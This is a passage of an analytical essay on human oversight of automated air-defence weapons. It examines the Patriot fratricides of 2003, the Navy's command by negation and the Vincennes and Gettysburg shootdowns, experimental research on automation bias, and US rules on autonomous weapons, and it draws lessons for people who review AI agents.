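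Measured against sorties, the rate is much lower, at two aircraft in 41,000, or about one in 20,500. Both figures are correct, and a hypothetical example shows how they can be consistent. Suppose a system mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for an enemy missile and never misses a real missile. Over 41,000 sorties, it raises about four false alarms and nine true ones. It identifies about 99.99% of friendly flights correctly, but about 31% of its alarms are false.

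An operator who watches such a system on ordinary days will see it identify aircraft correctly again and again and will come to trust it, but that experience is of very little help in judging whether to believe the next alarm. The Defense Science Board made the same connection less formally. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for a sky in which friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. It wanted operators to have more involvement and control.

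### Training, identification or software?

Hawley puts much of the blame on unquestioned trust and on training that consisted of drills. In 2004 Hawley's team read the official inquiries, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train. They found that Hawley's Army colleagues had treated air battles much like setting up the equipment, as a routine to master. Units tested crews on that routine, so crews who performed it well believed they were ready for combat. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions, in the battery's van and at the battalion. Its own board of inquiry criticized the "rote drills" and called Patriot "too lethal" for crews with such limited training.

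This explains well the behaviour of the crew that shot down the Tornado. They were competent by the Army's standard, which didn't include doubting the computer. It also helps to explain the F-18 shootdown, where the fatal gap in knowledge was about the system's mode. Hawley argues more broadly that when a crew lacks the training to oversee an automated system, nobody is really overseeing it, because the crew's presence doesn't change what happens, even if they press the button.

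*Machine Failing* argues that more experienced operators probably would not have made much difference, because the problems with identification would have left them very little time or information with which to overrule the computer. That is too pessimistic about the Tornado, if the British inquiry was right that a delay would probably have led to reclassification. Even if an expert crew could not identify the object, they might have known that the computer sometimes mistook aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. Operational tests had already revealed this weakness, but according to Paul Scharre, a writer on autonomous weapons whom *Machine Failing* cites, the Army neither corrected it nor included it in operators' training.

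The Defense Science Board gave more weight to identification and communication. The encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly in the war, as it had in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. It also found that Patriot, the Navy's AEGIS ships and airborne radar aircraft did not routinely share and match what they detected. A battery could be "very much alone", and even its closest connection, to its battalion, was sometimes weak.

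This again fits the Tornado closely. A working IFF reply from the aircraft would have prevented the classification, and a wider view of the airspace would probably have led the crew to recognize a friendly aircraft with broken equipment. It fits the F-18 less well. The battalion's order reached the batteries, and a slower or broken link might have saved the pilot. Better IFF might not have helped, because the system was targeting a missile that didn't exist rather than the F-18. Data from other radars could have helped if it had shown nothing where Patriot reported a missile.

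*Machine Failing* looks further back, to how the Army and its contractor, Raytheon, developed the software. They followed a waterfall process, in which they fixed the requirements, then designed and built the system, and let operators test it properly only near the end. By then a basic change was too expensive. The article's clearest example comes from 1991, when Patriot failed to intercept a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. A timing error grew worse the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they assumed crews would restart the computer more often. Talking to the crews might have corrected that assumption.

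The Tornado shootdown supports this explanation, since the computer's tendency to confuse aircraft with missiles was a known problem that remained after testing. But the Army still had some control over the missile criteria once the system was in Kuwait. If McCarthy is right that the crew could have entered narrower values by hand, the headquarters that didn't tell them to is partly responsible for the failure. For the F-18, *Machine Failing* accepts that false tracks created by several radars were relatively hard to foresee.

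The software's design, however, explains the F-18 shootdown better than the false track does. Patriot's automatic mode was mostly all or nothing, as Hawley explains, so commanders who wanted a second look before firing had to improvise one with the launchers. A built-in pause would have let the director prepare the launchers and still make a separate decision to fire. The director's misunderstanding was a human error, but it arose from a workaround that commanders used because the system lacked such a pause.

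The three explanations are more compatible than they first appear. Hawley's 2007 review warns against blaming the operators too heavily and traces their failings to choices that designers, trainers and commanders had made years earlier. The Defense Science Board listed the system's displays, software and automatic operation among its shortfalls. The main difference is over what to repair first. If the Army could have fixed only one thing before the invasion, teaching crews about the known confusion between aircraft and missiles would probably have been the quickest way to improve the Tornado's chances. It would have helped the F-18 less, because preventing that shootdown required a clear separation between preparing to fire and firing.

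### Too centralized or too decentralized?

The table sets out who could have stopped a shot in each arrangement, and what got in the way.

| Who | Could they stop the shot? | What they lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Battery crew, 23 March | Yes, by waiting or halting the engagement | A wider view of the airspace and practice with false alarms |
| Battalion headquarters, 23 March | Probably not in the time available | A direct link to the battery |
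| Tactical director, 2 April | Yes, by leaving the launchers on standby | Awareness of what "ready" would do in automatic mode |
| Battery crews, 2 April | In principle, by halting or aborting | Probably any reason to question the battalion's order |
| Air Force authority, after 2 April | Yes, by withholding permission | Often, enough time to say yes |

Taken alone, the Tornado shootdown might suggest that Patriot was too decentralized. An isolated crew used a local right of self-defence and killed two allies, while people with a better picture were elsewhere. If the crew had needed permission, the request would probably have been stuck in the radio relay while the Tornado flew on and its track changed.

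But the crew had very little of the independence that mission command is supposed to provide. Others had written the classification criteria, rules of engagement and drills, and had taught the crew to follow them fast. Although the crew fired the missiles, their superiors had largely decided in advance when they would do so. Mission command also requires competence and shared understanding, and the Army had given the crew too little of either. More freedom to decide wouldn't have helped a crew who had learned to accept the computer's classifications, but with better preparation they might have waited, even with the same formal authority.

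The F-18 shootdown seems to point the other way, because the second look belonged to a battalion officer, the director, whose order led to the shot. But the director didn't make the decision to fire in any useful sense, since the computer fired as soon as the launchers were ready. One could still argue that control was too centralized, because the director was too far from the batteries to have their mode in mind. However, giving the battery crews more say would have helped only if they'd had time to use it. Switching the batteries to semi-automatic mode would have given them that time without moving any authority up or down the chain of command, but it would also have slowed their response to a real ballistic missile, perhaps by too much.

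Perrow would recognize the difficulty, since Patriot needed both a wide central view and fast local judgement. The two shootdowns also show that a machine can have more latitude than anyone intended, whether control is central or local. On 23 March, a local crew was permitted to fire because of how the computer had labelled the target. On 2 April, a superior's preparatory order led to a shot because of the mode the computer was in. Asking only whether the battery or the battalion was in charge overlooks the computer's role in both cases.

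Army officials later came to think that two people in a van were no longer enough to make the firing decision. Hawley describes a new Fire Coordination Center at the battalion command post, modelled on the control rooms of Navy AEGIS cruisers, which would take over that decision if it proved successful. The center was meant to give a larger team a better view, provided the team could still decide in time. The Army tested the center in 2006 along with new software it had written to correct faults from the war.

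Simulated fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still far too frequent in the test. But the unit's lack of skill made it hard to judge the new arrangement itself. Hawley's team had seen before the test that the unit was completing its training events without reaching the required level. The Army had improved where the decision was made, but the people making it weren't yet ready. By 2017 trainees were learning to question the system's classifications, and their courses included cases like those of 2003. But the courses were not much longer, and the Army still moved operators to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

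## Does a culture that favours human judgement do better?

The Army was copying the Navy when it planned a larger team to make Patriot's firing decisions. The Navy's AEGIS system, which links a warship's radars, computers and missiles, has automation much like Patriot's, but the Navy leaves more of the work to people. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares how the two services ran these systems and concludes that the Army tended to favour the machine's decisions and the Navy human ones. Even so, the Navy shot down an airliner in 1988 and one of its own fighters in 2024.

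### Similar automation in two services

In both systems, operators choose how much to leave to the computer, and Kahn and colleagues match the settings like this:

| What the computer does | AEGIS | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks objects while people identify them | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| Identifies tracks | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | Automatic identification mode |
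| Picks out threats while people decide whether to fire | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
| Fires unless a person halts it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

In AEGIS, a "doctrine" is a set of rules that operators switch on in the computer. They can switch on the identification rules separately. For example, a crew can have the computer send IFF challenges to everything in a chosen area and still decide for itself what each track is. Patriot's automatic mode was closer to all or nothing. AEGIS's design, as well as the Navy's attitude to machines, therefore gave Navy crews more places to step in.

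The services also differed in staffing, doctrine and training. On an AEGIS ship, several qualified officers and enlisted sailors work on identifying a track, and they can do it by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because ballistic missiles leave so little time to decide. The Army's drills then taught crews to trust the system. In a 1991 training manual, the Navy told sailors that their IFF equipment might well be faulty and that they should send as many aircraft as possible to look at a contact that didn't reply.

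The same passage of the Navy manual, however, tells sailors who are short of time and have received no correct reply that "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Navy taught its crews to doubt the equipment, but it did not teach them to hold fire when they were unsure. This is understandable on a ship that one missile could sink, but it means that a broken IFF set endangers friendly aircraft even in a service that prefers human decisions.

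### Acting unless a superior objects

The Navy calls its way of delegating "command by negation." An admiral in charge of a group of ships assigns each kind of fighting to a subordinate, such as one for air and missile defence and another for submarines. Under the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 3-32*, the American doctrine for joint operations at sea, these subordinates take whatever action is required "without delay" and keep the admiral informed, and the admiral can forbid any particular action. *JP 3-32* explains that ships are often far apart, so a force has to plan its responses in advance and let subordinates carry them out. Other navies and armies use the same idea, and the Australian Army Research Centre treats "command by veto" as another name for it.

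Under command by negation, a ship's captain may act unless the admiral vetoes the action, so the admiral is on the loop. The veto works only if the admiral knows what the captain is doing and can reach the captain in time. Otherwise the admiral's silence counts as permission, unlike under the Air Force's later rule for Patriot, which in effect treated silence as a refusal.

The Joint Chiefs present command by negation as part of mission command. However, *Mission Command and the United States Navy* (Schaub, 2017) places it closer to detailed command, because it relies on constant communication to keep a central commander informed enough to overrule people. Schaub, an Army major who wrote the paper as a student at the Naval War College, also thinks command by negation implies distrust and so discourages initiative.

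Schaub overstates the case in describing command by negation as a default requirement for approval, because subordinates are formally free to act unless a superior objects. Schaub's point about communication is stronger. The Joint Chiefs expect command by negation to be especially useful when an enemy jams radio signals, but jamming also prevents the admiral from objecting. The captain can keep fighting, as the doctrine is meant to allow, but no superior can stop a mistake.

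A command culture that favours human judgement does not determine how much a captain leaves to AEGIS. The Army later adopted mission command as its whole philosophy of command, yet it was the Army that made automatic fire the default.

### The Vincennes, 1988

In 1988, during the Iran-Iraq War, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The Vincennes, one of the first ships with the AEGIS combat system, was fighting Iranian vessels at the time. Intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

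According to Kahn and colleagues, AEGIS worked correctly, and its data showed a civilian aircraft climbing. But the crew reported a military aircraft that was descending, as an attacker might, and the ship fired.

Kahn and colleagues present this as a case in which bias against automation caused harm. That doesn't quite fit their own description, in which the crew of the Vincennes apparently never took in what the display showed, rather than reading it and rejecting it. Stress and the expectation of an attack could explain that without any distrust of machines. The 1991 manual doesn't resolve this either, because the Navy published it three years after the shootdown. If the crew misread the data, telling them to trust AEGIS more might not have saved the airliner.

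The crew of the Vincennes turned correct data into a wrong decision, so a human check can add errors as well as remove them. In an invented example, a computer labels 1,000 tracks and gets 10 wrong. A crew that accepts every label ends up with 10 mistakes. Another crew checks every label, catches half of the computer's errors, and wrongly changes 1% of the correct labels. It ends up with about 15 mistakes, five that it missed and ten of its own. If the computer gets 100 labels wrong instead, the first crew ends up with 100 mistakes and the second with 59.

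Human judgement is therefore more useful when the machine performs poorly. The example treats all mistakes as equal, although shooting down an airliner and failing to stop a missile have very different consequences. But the reasoning applies to any reviewer of an AI agent. A company will overrate its reviewers if it counts the bad actions they stop but not the good ones they block or spoil.

### The Gettysburg, 2024

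In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the ships around the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. Its captain was therefore one of the subordinates whom command by negation authorizes to act. In December 2025 the Navy released a heavily redacted investigation of what followed.

On the evening of 21 December, the carrier's aircraft attacked targets of the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen. The Houthis struck back sooner than the Gettysburg's crew expected. *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites an official who told TWZ that the American ships shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two drones around the time of the accident. The crew therefore had good reason to expect more missiles.

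In the early hours of 22 December, several F/A-18s were returning to the carrier. People aboard the Gettysburg believed that all the friendly aircraft had landed. The jets appeared on their screens as "unknown", and the team in the ship's combat information center mistook them for cruise missiles. The ship fired a missile at one jet, whose two crew members ejected just before it hit. About a minute later, the ship fired at a second jet and missed by about 100 feet. According to the Air Force Times account of the investigation, it also targeted a third jet but didn't fire.

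The ship had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the radar plane overhead had a fault. Link 16, the network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening. The ship's IFF had been breaking down on and off for weeks, but the sailors on watch didn't know it wasn't working, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

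The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) states that no mechanical failure contributed, but it also lists several of these faults. A Navy official told TWZ that the service had since spent over $55 million correcting deficiencies in AEGIS, and that the IFF problem affected other ships too. The equipment almost certainly contributed, but investigators blamed the captain's decision to fire, which they called "neither reasonable nor prudent" given everything the captain could have known.

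Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* reports that investigators also found people up and down the chain of command had relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The accounts of the investigation don't describe a computer recommending that the crew fire at the jets, though. The crew wrongly assumed that Link 16 and IFF were working and would have identified a friendly aircraft. They then took the missing label as evidence of an enemy, when a fault could have caused it. The Navy had taught sailors about this danger in 1991, but the lesson was of little use to a watch that nobody had told about the fault. Someone overseeing an AI agent can similarly misread a monitoring page that shows no warnings because the monitor itself has stopped.

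### Why nobody stopped the second missile

The captain had what investigators called "low situational awareness", and the team was unable to help the captain regain it. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists among the causes a lack of "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly or stepping in when somebody is making a mistake. According to the investigation, as quoted in Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*, sailors across the group had enough information and time to prevent the accident.

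The public version of the report doesn't establish that the sailors kept quiet because they were afraid of the captain. Investigators also found that the watch lacked proficiency, and the confusion that led the captain to fire may have kept sailors quiet too. The captain had questioned superiors earlier that night, calling them to raise concern about a change in the jets' tasks. Rochlin and colleagues found a habit of speaking up on carrier flight decks, but it evidently doesn't extend to every escort's control room.

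The admiral's staff could also have objected. During the first engagement, their lawyer noticed friendly markings on what was supposed to be a missile. Then a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us". The battle watch captain, the officer running the watch, gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. TWZ reports that people ignored or didn't hear calls to cease fire. The investigation concluded that the admiral should have stopped the shot at the second jet.

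That would have meant acting within about a minute. The Navy's rule gave the admiral a clear right to veto, and the staff had some of the information needed to use it, but five minutes was far too slow. A veto only works if somebody is watching closely and has already decided what would justify it. Letting anyone who heard the radio call order a halt might have been faster, but the next contact might have been a real missile.

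Some of the conditions for wide delegation were missing before the ships reached the Red Sea. The captain of the Gettysburg had the authority that mission command gives a subordinate, but not the shared understanding that is supposed to come with it. A shortage of refuelling ships had cut the group's planned ten-day exercise to two days, and the Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the accident with the group. It took no part in planning the strike, and its watch didn't understand when the jets would leave and return. One official told investigators that "we never really got a chance to learn from the integration".

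Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the blame for not assessing how much risk had built up in the group. He wrote that an accurate assessment would have inspired "a questioning attitude". The Navy relieved the captain in January 2025 but has kept the other penalties secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished anyone for staying silent. Knowing this would help show what its officers now expect to be blamed for.

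### Three F-15s over Kuwait

On 2 March 2026, local time, three American F-15E fighters went down over Kuwait during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members survived. CENTCOM, the U.S. command for the region, announced the same day in *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake. After the Patriot cases, many readers probably pictured a missile battery on the ground, perhaps with a crew that trusted its computer too much.

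Later reports suggested that a fighter pilot was responsible. Ryan, in *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es*, relays press accounts that a single Kuwaiti fighter may have launched three missiles while responding to drones. Officials had not confirmed this when Ryan wrote. The first announcement may still have been correct, because a fighter defending its country's airspace is arguably part of its air defences.

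If the later reports are right, the incident is weak evidence about automatic weapons, although the pilot may still have relied on faulty information from a machine. A newer case calls for the same caution. CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) quotes the U.S. command as saying that the pilot ejected on 4 December because of "incorrect targeting by another U.S. aircraft". The quotation doesn't specify whether a person or a computer chose the target.

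### Comparing two services

Kahn and colleagues argue convincingly that two organizations can govern similar automation very differently. The Vincennes and Gettysburg cases also show that such accidents can still happen when a service prefers human decisions. Neither point establishes which service made fewer mistakes per decision.

Even a complete count of the shots in one short war would not settle the question. If a service also fired eleven times, but its true rate of mistaken shots was one in eleven, half of Patriot's two in eleven, it would still destroy two or more friendly aircraft about 26% of the time, assuming each shot was independent. An observer could easily see two equally bad records and miss a large difference in safety. The shots are not really independent either, since one mistaken picture of the sky led the Gettysburg to fire twice within about a minute.

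The best argument for the Navy is that the Houthis had tried to attack its forces in the Red Sea more than 200 times before the Gettysburg fired. If each attempt led to one engagement, which is only a guess, two mistaken shots would make a rate of about 1%, compared with 18% for Patriot. But the Navy was defending against drones and cruise missiles for more than a year, while Patriot was defending against ballistic missiles for 30 days. The Navy also had two more decades to improve its equipment, and its ships had larger teams. Any of these differences could explain a lower rate, even if what the Navy taught its sailors about trusting machines had no effect.

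Accident reports also leave out cases where a sailor doubted a label and was right, or where a Patriot crew trusted the computer and stopped an incoming missile. A fairer test would give crews with different training the same simulated contacts, some of them mislabelled, and count both the errors they caught and the correct labels they changed.

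## Do training, teamwork and accountability change how people treat a machine's advice?

Researchers have run simpler versions of this test since the 1990s, usually with students or online volunteers instead of warship crews. They give people a task and a machine whose advice is sometimes wrong, then count how often people accept bad advice and reject good advice. Some of the conditions they vary are under an organization's control, such as what people learn beforehand, whether they work alone and what they are held accountable for.

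### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy, took a short aircraft-recognition test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 civilians in nine countries who had taken the same test in 2022. The civilians came from the 9,000 adults surveyed in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023). To match the cadets, the comparison includes only those aged 25 or under who had attended university.

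Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary, based on its wing taper and the shape of its wing tips and tail. They had five untimed practice rounds with feedback, then ten real rounds with 7 or 10 seconds per picture and some features partly or fully hidden. After participants answered, a "team member", either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, usually made a recommendation, and they could keep their answer or switch. The survey described the team member as having had extensive testing and training or as still undergoing them. Its recommendations were randomly right or wrong.

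To measure errors, the researchers used only the AI's advice in the five easier rounds, where participants could check the picture against a guide.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, as a share of all these rounds | 3.9% (20 of 516) | 9.0% (143 of 1,592) |
| Estimated chance of following the AI when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
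| Counted as rejecting correct advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row understates the risk of following bad advice because it includes the rounds in which the AI was right, about half of the total. The third row counts only rounds with wrong advice and adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI and background in AI. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1% for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3% for the public, don't overlap.

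Cadets also paid more attention than the public to how thoroughly the adviser had been tested, as an overseer should. Across all ten rounds, they switched 8.5% of the time for a fully tested adviser and 4.6% for one still in testing, whether the adviser was a person or a machine. The public's rates were 11.7% and 11.4%. The paper's summary tables give higher overall switching rates than its text does, so the contrast between the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages.

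The counts behind the last row of the table suggest that most cadets recorded as rejecting good advice were probably right already and had nothing to change. Kahn and colleagues interpret the row differently, as showing that cadets were as reluctant as civilians to accept good advice. The researchers treated advice as followed only if the participant switched to it. With 236 cadets and five easy rounds each, about 520 rounds should have included AI advice, so a total of 516 must include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. The AI was right in roughly 258 of those 516 rounds, and 229 of the 258 count as rejections. For all 229 to be real rejections, the cadets' first answers would have to have been wrong almost nine times in ten, which seems unlikely in easy rounds.

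If people did as well in the easy rounds as in practice, cadets accepted about half of the AI's valid corrections and civilians about a fifth. The cadets would then have been better at both resisting bad advice and accepting good advice. This estimate is only a guess, because practice scores may not carry over to rounds with a time limit. Still, the published figures don't establish that the two groups distrusted the machine equally.

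### Was it the training?

West Point teaches its cadets about AI and about decisions in war, and Kahn and colleagues suggest that this may explain the cadets' lower error rate. They acknowledge that they can't prove it. Cadets weren't randomly assigned to West Point, and the academy may attract or select careful people. The civilians also took the test three years earlier, before chatbots were in wide use.

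Another doubt is that many civilians may not have understood the task or tried very hard. They scored 52% in practice, about what guessing would produce on questions with two possible answers, even though these rounds had no time limit and gave feedback. Someone who is guessing has little reason to prefer their own guess to an adviser's. The cadets were volunteers too (236 of the 529 their course director emailed), but the test was obviously relevant to their future work. The statistical adjustment includes practice scores, but it can't fully account for effort.

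The adjustment also gives little support to the idea that knowing about AI protected the cadets. They scored much higher than the civilians on an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI, but these scores didn't significantly predict whether a person would follow wrong advice. If West Point's training helped, it may be because it taught cadets to check what they see.

Horowitz and Kahn's model of the full survey of 9,000 adults predicts that people with the least background in AI switch answers 20% of the time after its advice. The rate rises to 25% for people with a moderate background and falls to 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their competence. The survey compared different people, rather than the same people before and after a course, so it can't establish whether a one-hour introduction to AI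 would make a company's reviewers more trusting without making them more discerning. The switch rates also don't measure discernment, because a switch could be to a right answer as easily as to a wrong one.

Skill at the task also affected switching. People who got every practice round wrong switched after more than 25% of the AI's recommendations, while those with perfect scores switched after 18%. But when the adviser was a human analyst with extensive training, people switched about 24% of the time, however well they had done in practice. Skilled participants were more sceptical of machines but still deferred to a human expert, which could be a problem if that expert has just repeated what the machine said.

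In a civilian comparison, *AI Knows Best?* (2025) tested trained tutors and online participants on tutoring decisions. When the AI gave a wrong label with no explanation, tutors were wrong 66% of the time and online participants 75.5%. Expertise helped, but people who saw no AI suggestions did significantly better on the same questions.

### Two people in a simulated cockpit

Around 2000, the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied automation bias in aviation, where computers were taking over much of the work of monitoring flights. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes experiments in which students used a joystick to follow a moving target while they watched gauges and a map. An automated aid announced events that needed a response and told the students what to do. The students knew that the aid could make mistakes and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

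In the first experiment, the aid failed to announce six of 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of those six on average, while students without it missed 0.18. But students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89% of events, compared with 84% for those without it.

The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and students obeyed 3.92 of them on average even though the gauges contradicted them. Yet the students underestimated the aid's reliability, believing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when 94% were.

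Surveys of trust are weak evidence of what people will do. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed officers at the U.S. Army and Naval War Colleges about AI for strategic decisions and found that their trust depended on a mix of technical, operational and oversight considerations. The findings help explain what experienced officers want from such a system, but they don't show whether those officers would notice a bad recommendation when tired.

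Skitka's second experiment compared 48 pairs of students with 48 students working alone. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. On average, participants obeyed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions, or 54%. A pair would have obeyed only about 29% if each member had checked independently with that error rate and either could stop a mistake.

The students in each pair weren't independent in that way, because one, the pilot, pressed all the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch the display and worked through multiplication problems. The co-pilot may have been too busy, or each may have relied on the other, and the experiment can't separate these explanations. The setup is still a fair model of many offices, where the second reviewer has another job to do.

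The same experiment also tested training, which was assigned at random. Some students were told they could check the aid's instructions, others were told they must, and a third group was also taught about automation bias and the errors it causes. The third group obeyed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for the first. Neither ordering students to check nor adding the word "Verify" to every instruction on the screen produced a reliable improvement. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the crew study, in which they also concluded that teaching people about automation bias reduced errors of commission but not omission.

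This is better evidence for training than the West Point comparison, although the effect was modest. Students who had learned about automation bias still obeyed 43% of the wrong instructions. The "Verify" label probably failed because it appeared beside both good and bad instructions, so it didn't show which ones needed checking.

Hearing other people's opinions can also make people trust a machine less without helping them judge it better. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) gave some of its 428 participants the opinions of human peers alongside an AI's recommendation. These participants relied on the AI less, whether it was right or wrong, and their reliance fell further the more the peers disagreed with it.

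### Answering for the result

Accountability can make people more careful, depending on what they are accountable for. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports five experiments in which people could decline to answer a question. People with access to an AI's advice almost never declined, even though the advice was usually wrong. When nothing was at stake, they answered more questions than people without the AI but got fewer right.

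When people were rewarded for accuracy, they asked for the AI's advice less often, overrode it more, and gave more accurate answers. But they still declined to answer far less often than people who had no AI. A reviewer who can't tell whether an action is safe should say so and refer it to someone else, and seeing an AI's answer may make that less likely. The paper compares its result to earlier work by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, who found that holding people accountable for accuracy reduced errors of commission. Being rewarded for accuracy isn't quite the same as having to explain oneself, but both direct attention to getting the answer right.

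A simulated combat task gave a similar result. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students identified targets with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

Professional pilots responded differently. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on some pilots in a flight simulator and found no significant effect. But pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked the automation more and made fewer errors. The imposed accountability may have added little because professionals already expect to answer for mistakes. Careful pilots may also be more likely to say they feel accountable, in which case the feeling didn't cause them to check more.

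Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability and automation, and turned to the larger literature on how people justify decisions to one another. In those studies, accountability usually helped most when people knew before deciding that they would have to explain themselves and didn't know what their audience wanted to hear, though Wilkins points out that people at work generally do know their audience.

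If people know that their commander wants quick approvals, requiring them to account for each decision may encourage them to approve quickly. The same requirement might work well under a commander who has praised people for halting things.

Wilkins also tested whether accountability has an effect without an authority figure in the room. Half of 40 participants in a computer game expected an interview afterwards, while the other half believed nobody was collecting data. The groups played differently, but the second group had been led to think the game didn't count, so the difference may have had little to do with having to explain themselves.

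More time may also help. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) cites an experiment in which people who had more time to decide relied more on their own knowledge and less on the AI's recommendation. Horowitz and Kahn's participants switched answers after AI advice about 3.5 percentage points more often in the harder rounds, but those rounds had both less time and worse pictures, so the shorter time may not have been the cause.

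### Trusting a machine too little

The largest recent military experiment found people reluctant to follow a machine's advice, whereas much of this research looks for people who follow it too readily. *Black Box Warfare* (2026) describes two experiments with a replica of a real AI targeting aid. According to its abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the 2,015 Israeli military personnel who took part showed strong "algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike risked high collateral damage. Adding explanations of the AI's advice reduced the aversion.

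The participants were not necessarily making a mistake. Someone who refuses a recommendation to strike near civilians may be cautious about the strike rather than suspicious of the machine. Explanations that make people accept more recommendations help only if they increase acceptance of good recommendations more than bad ones.

In the experiments in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), the AI was right 75% of the time. People overrode about 28% of its correct advice and 39% of its incorrect advice, so they had only a slight ability to tell the two apart. With richer displays, they agreed with the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong.

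| | Simplest display | Richest display |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's advice when it was right | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Overrode the AI's advice when it was wrong | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Right decisions per 100 | About 62 | About 67 |

Someone who accepted all of the machine's advice would have made 75 right decisions in 100. Human reviewers made fewer with either display, though they came closer to 75 with the richer one.

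Which display is better depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. For every 100 decisions, people using the richer display reject about seven fewer good recommendations and accept about two more bad ones. It is the better choice unless accepting a bad recommendation is more than about three and a half times as harmful as rejecting a good one. The richer display is probably better for an agent that suggests wording for an email, but if the agent may delete customer records, a display that leaves people more suspicious could be better, even though they'd make more mistakes overall.

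### Subordinates and volunteers

None of these experiments varied command culture. The West Point study compared people inside one military institution with people outside it, not two ways of commanding. A cadet who ignored the AI in the survey didn't contradict a superior, delay an operation or risk a bad report. None of the experiments tested rank directly either, so they can't show whether a lieutenant would refuse a recommendation that a colonel had already accepted.

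The National Academies' *Workload Transition*, a review of how teams cope with sudden demands, suggests that a military chain of command might either help or hinder a crew in sharing information under stress. Testing this would require teams with real leaders. Researchers could give every team the same AI agent, but assign some teams a leader who reviews every refusal in advance and others a leader who lets members halt an action and report afterwards. Each leader would either praise or reprimand the first unnecessary halt. Over the following weeks, researchers would count how many of the agent's mistakes each team catches and how many actions it blocks needlessly.

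The length of such a test would matter because trust grows with experience. The West Point survey took most cadets about 12 minutes, and its AI was wrong about half the time. An agent that an organization uses every day should be wrong far less often. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found people make more automation bias errors when an aid is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

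## How do armed forces with different command cultures place human checks on AI?

Armed forces are adopting AI without waiting for such a test. The United States says it practices mission command and publishes its rules on who must approve an autonomous weapon. China's military is more centralized and publishes less, so outsiders infer its plans mostly from what its officers write. Both countries' documents record intentions. Evidence of how people actually use military AI is scarcer and comes mainly from the war in Ukraine, American auditors and a few war games.

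### Washington approves the weapon, a commander approves its use

The main American rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further input from an operator. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* distinguishes the directive's categories by the human's role. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that a human "in the loop" has selected. An operator-supervised weapon selects targets itself while a human "on the loop" watches and can halt it. A fully autonomous weapon does not need a human to select its targets or supervise it.

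Senior officials in Washington must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before any unit receives it. They look for evidence that the weapon works in realistic conditions, and that it will break off an engagement or request an operator's input if it can't stay within its commander's limits. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

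Once a unit has the weapon, its commander and operators decide whether to use it. The directive requires designs that let them exercise an appropriate level of human judgement over the use of force, but the meaning of "appropriate" is deliberately left open. The Congressional Research Service explains that American officials think the right level varies with the weapon and the setting. These officials also think a person can exercise judgement without manual control, by deciding when, where and why to use the weapon.

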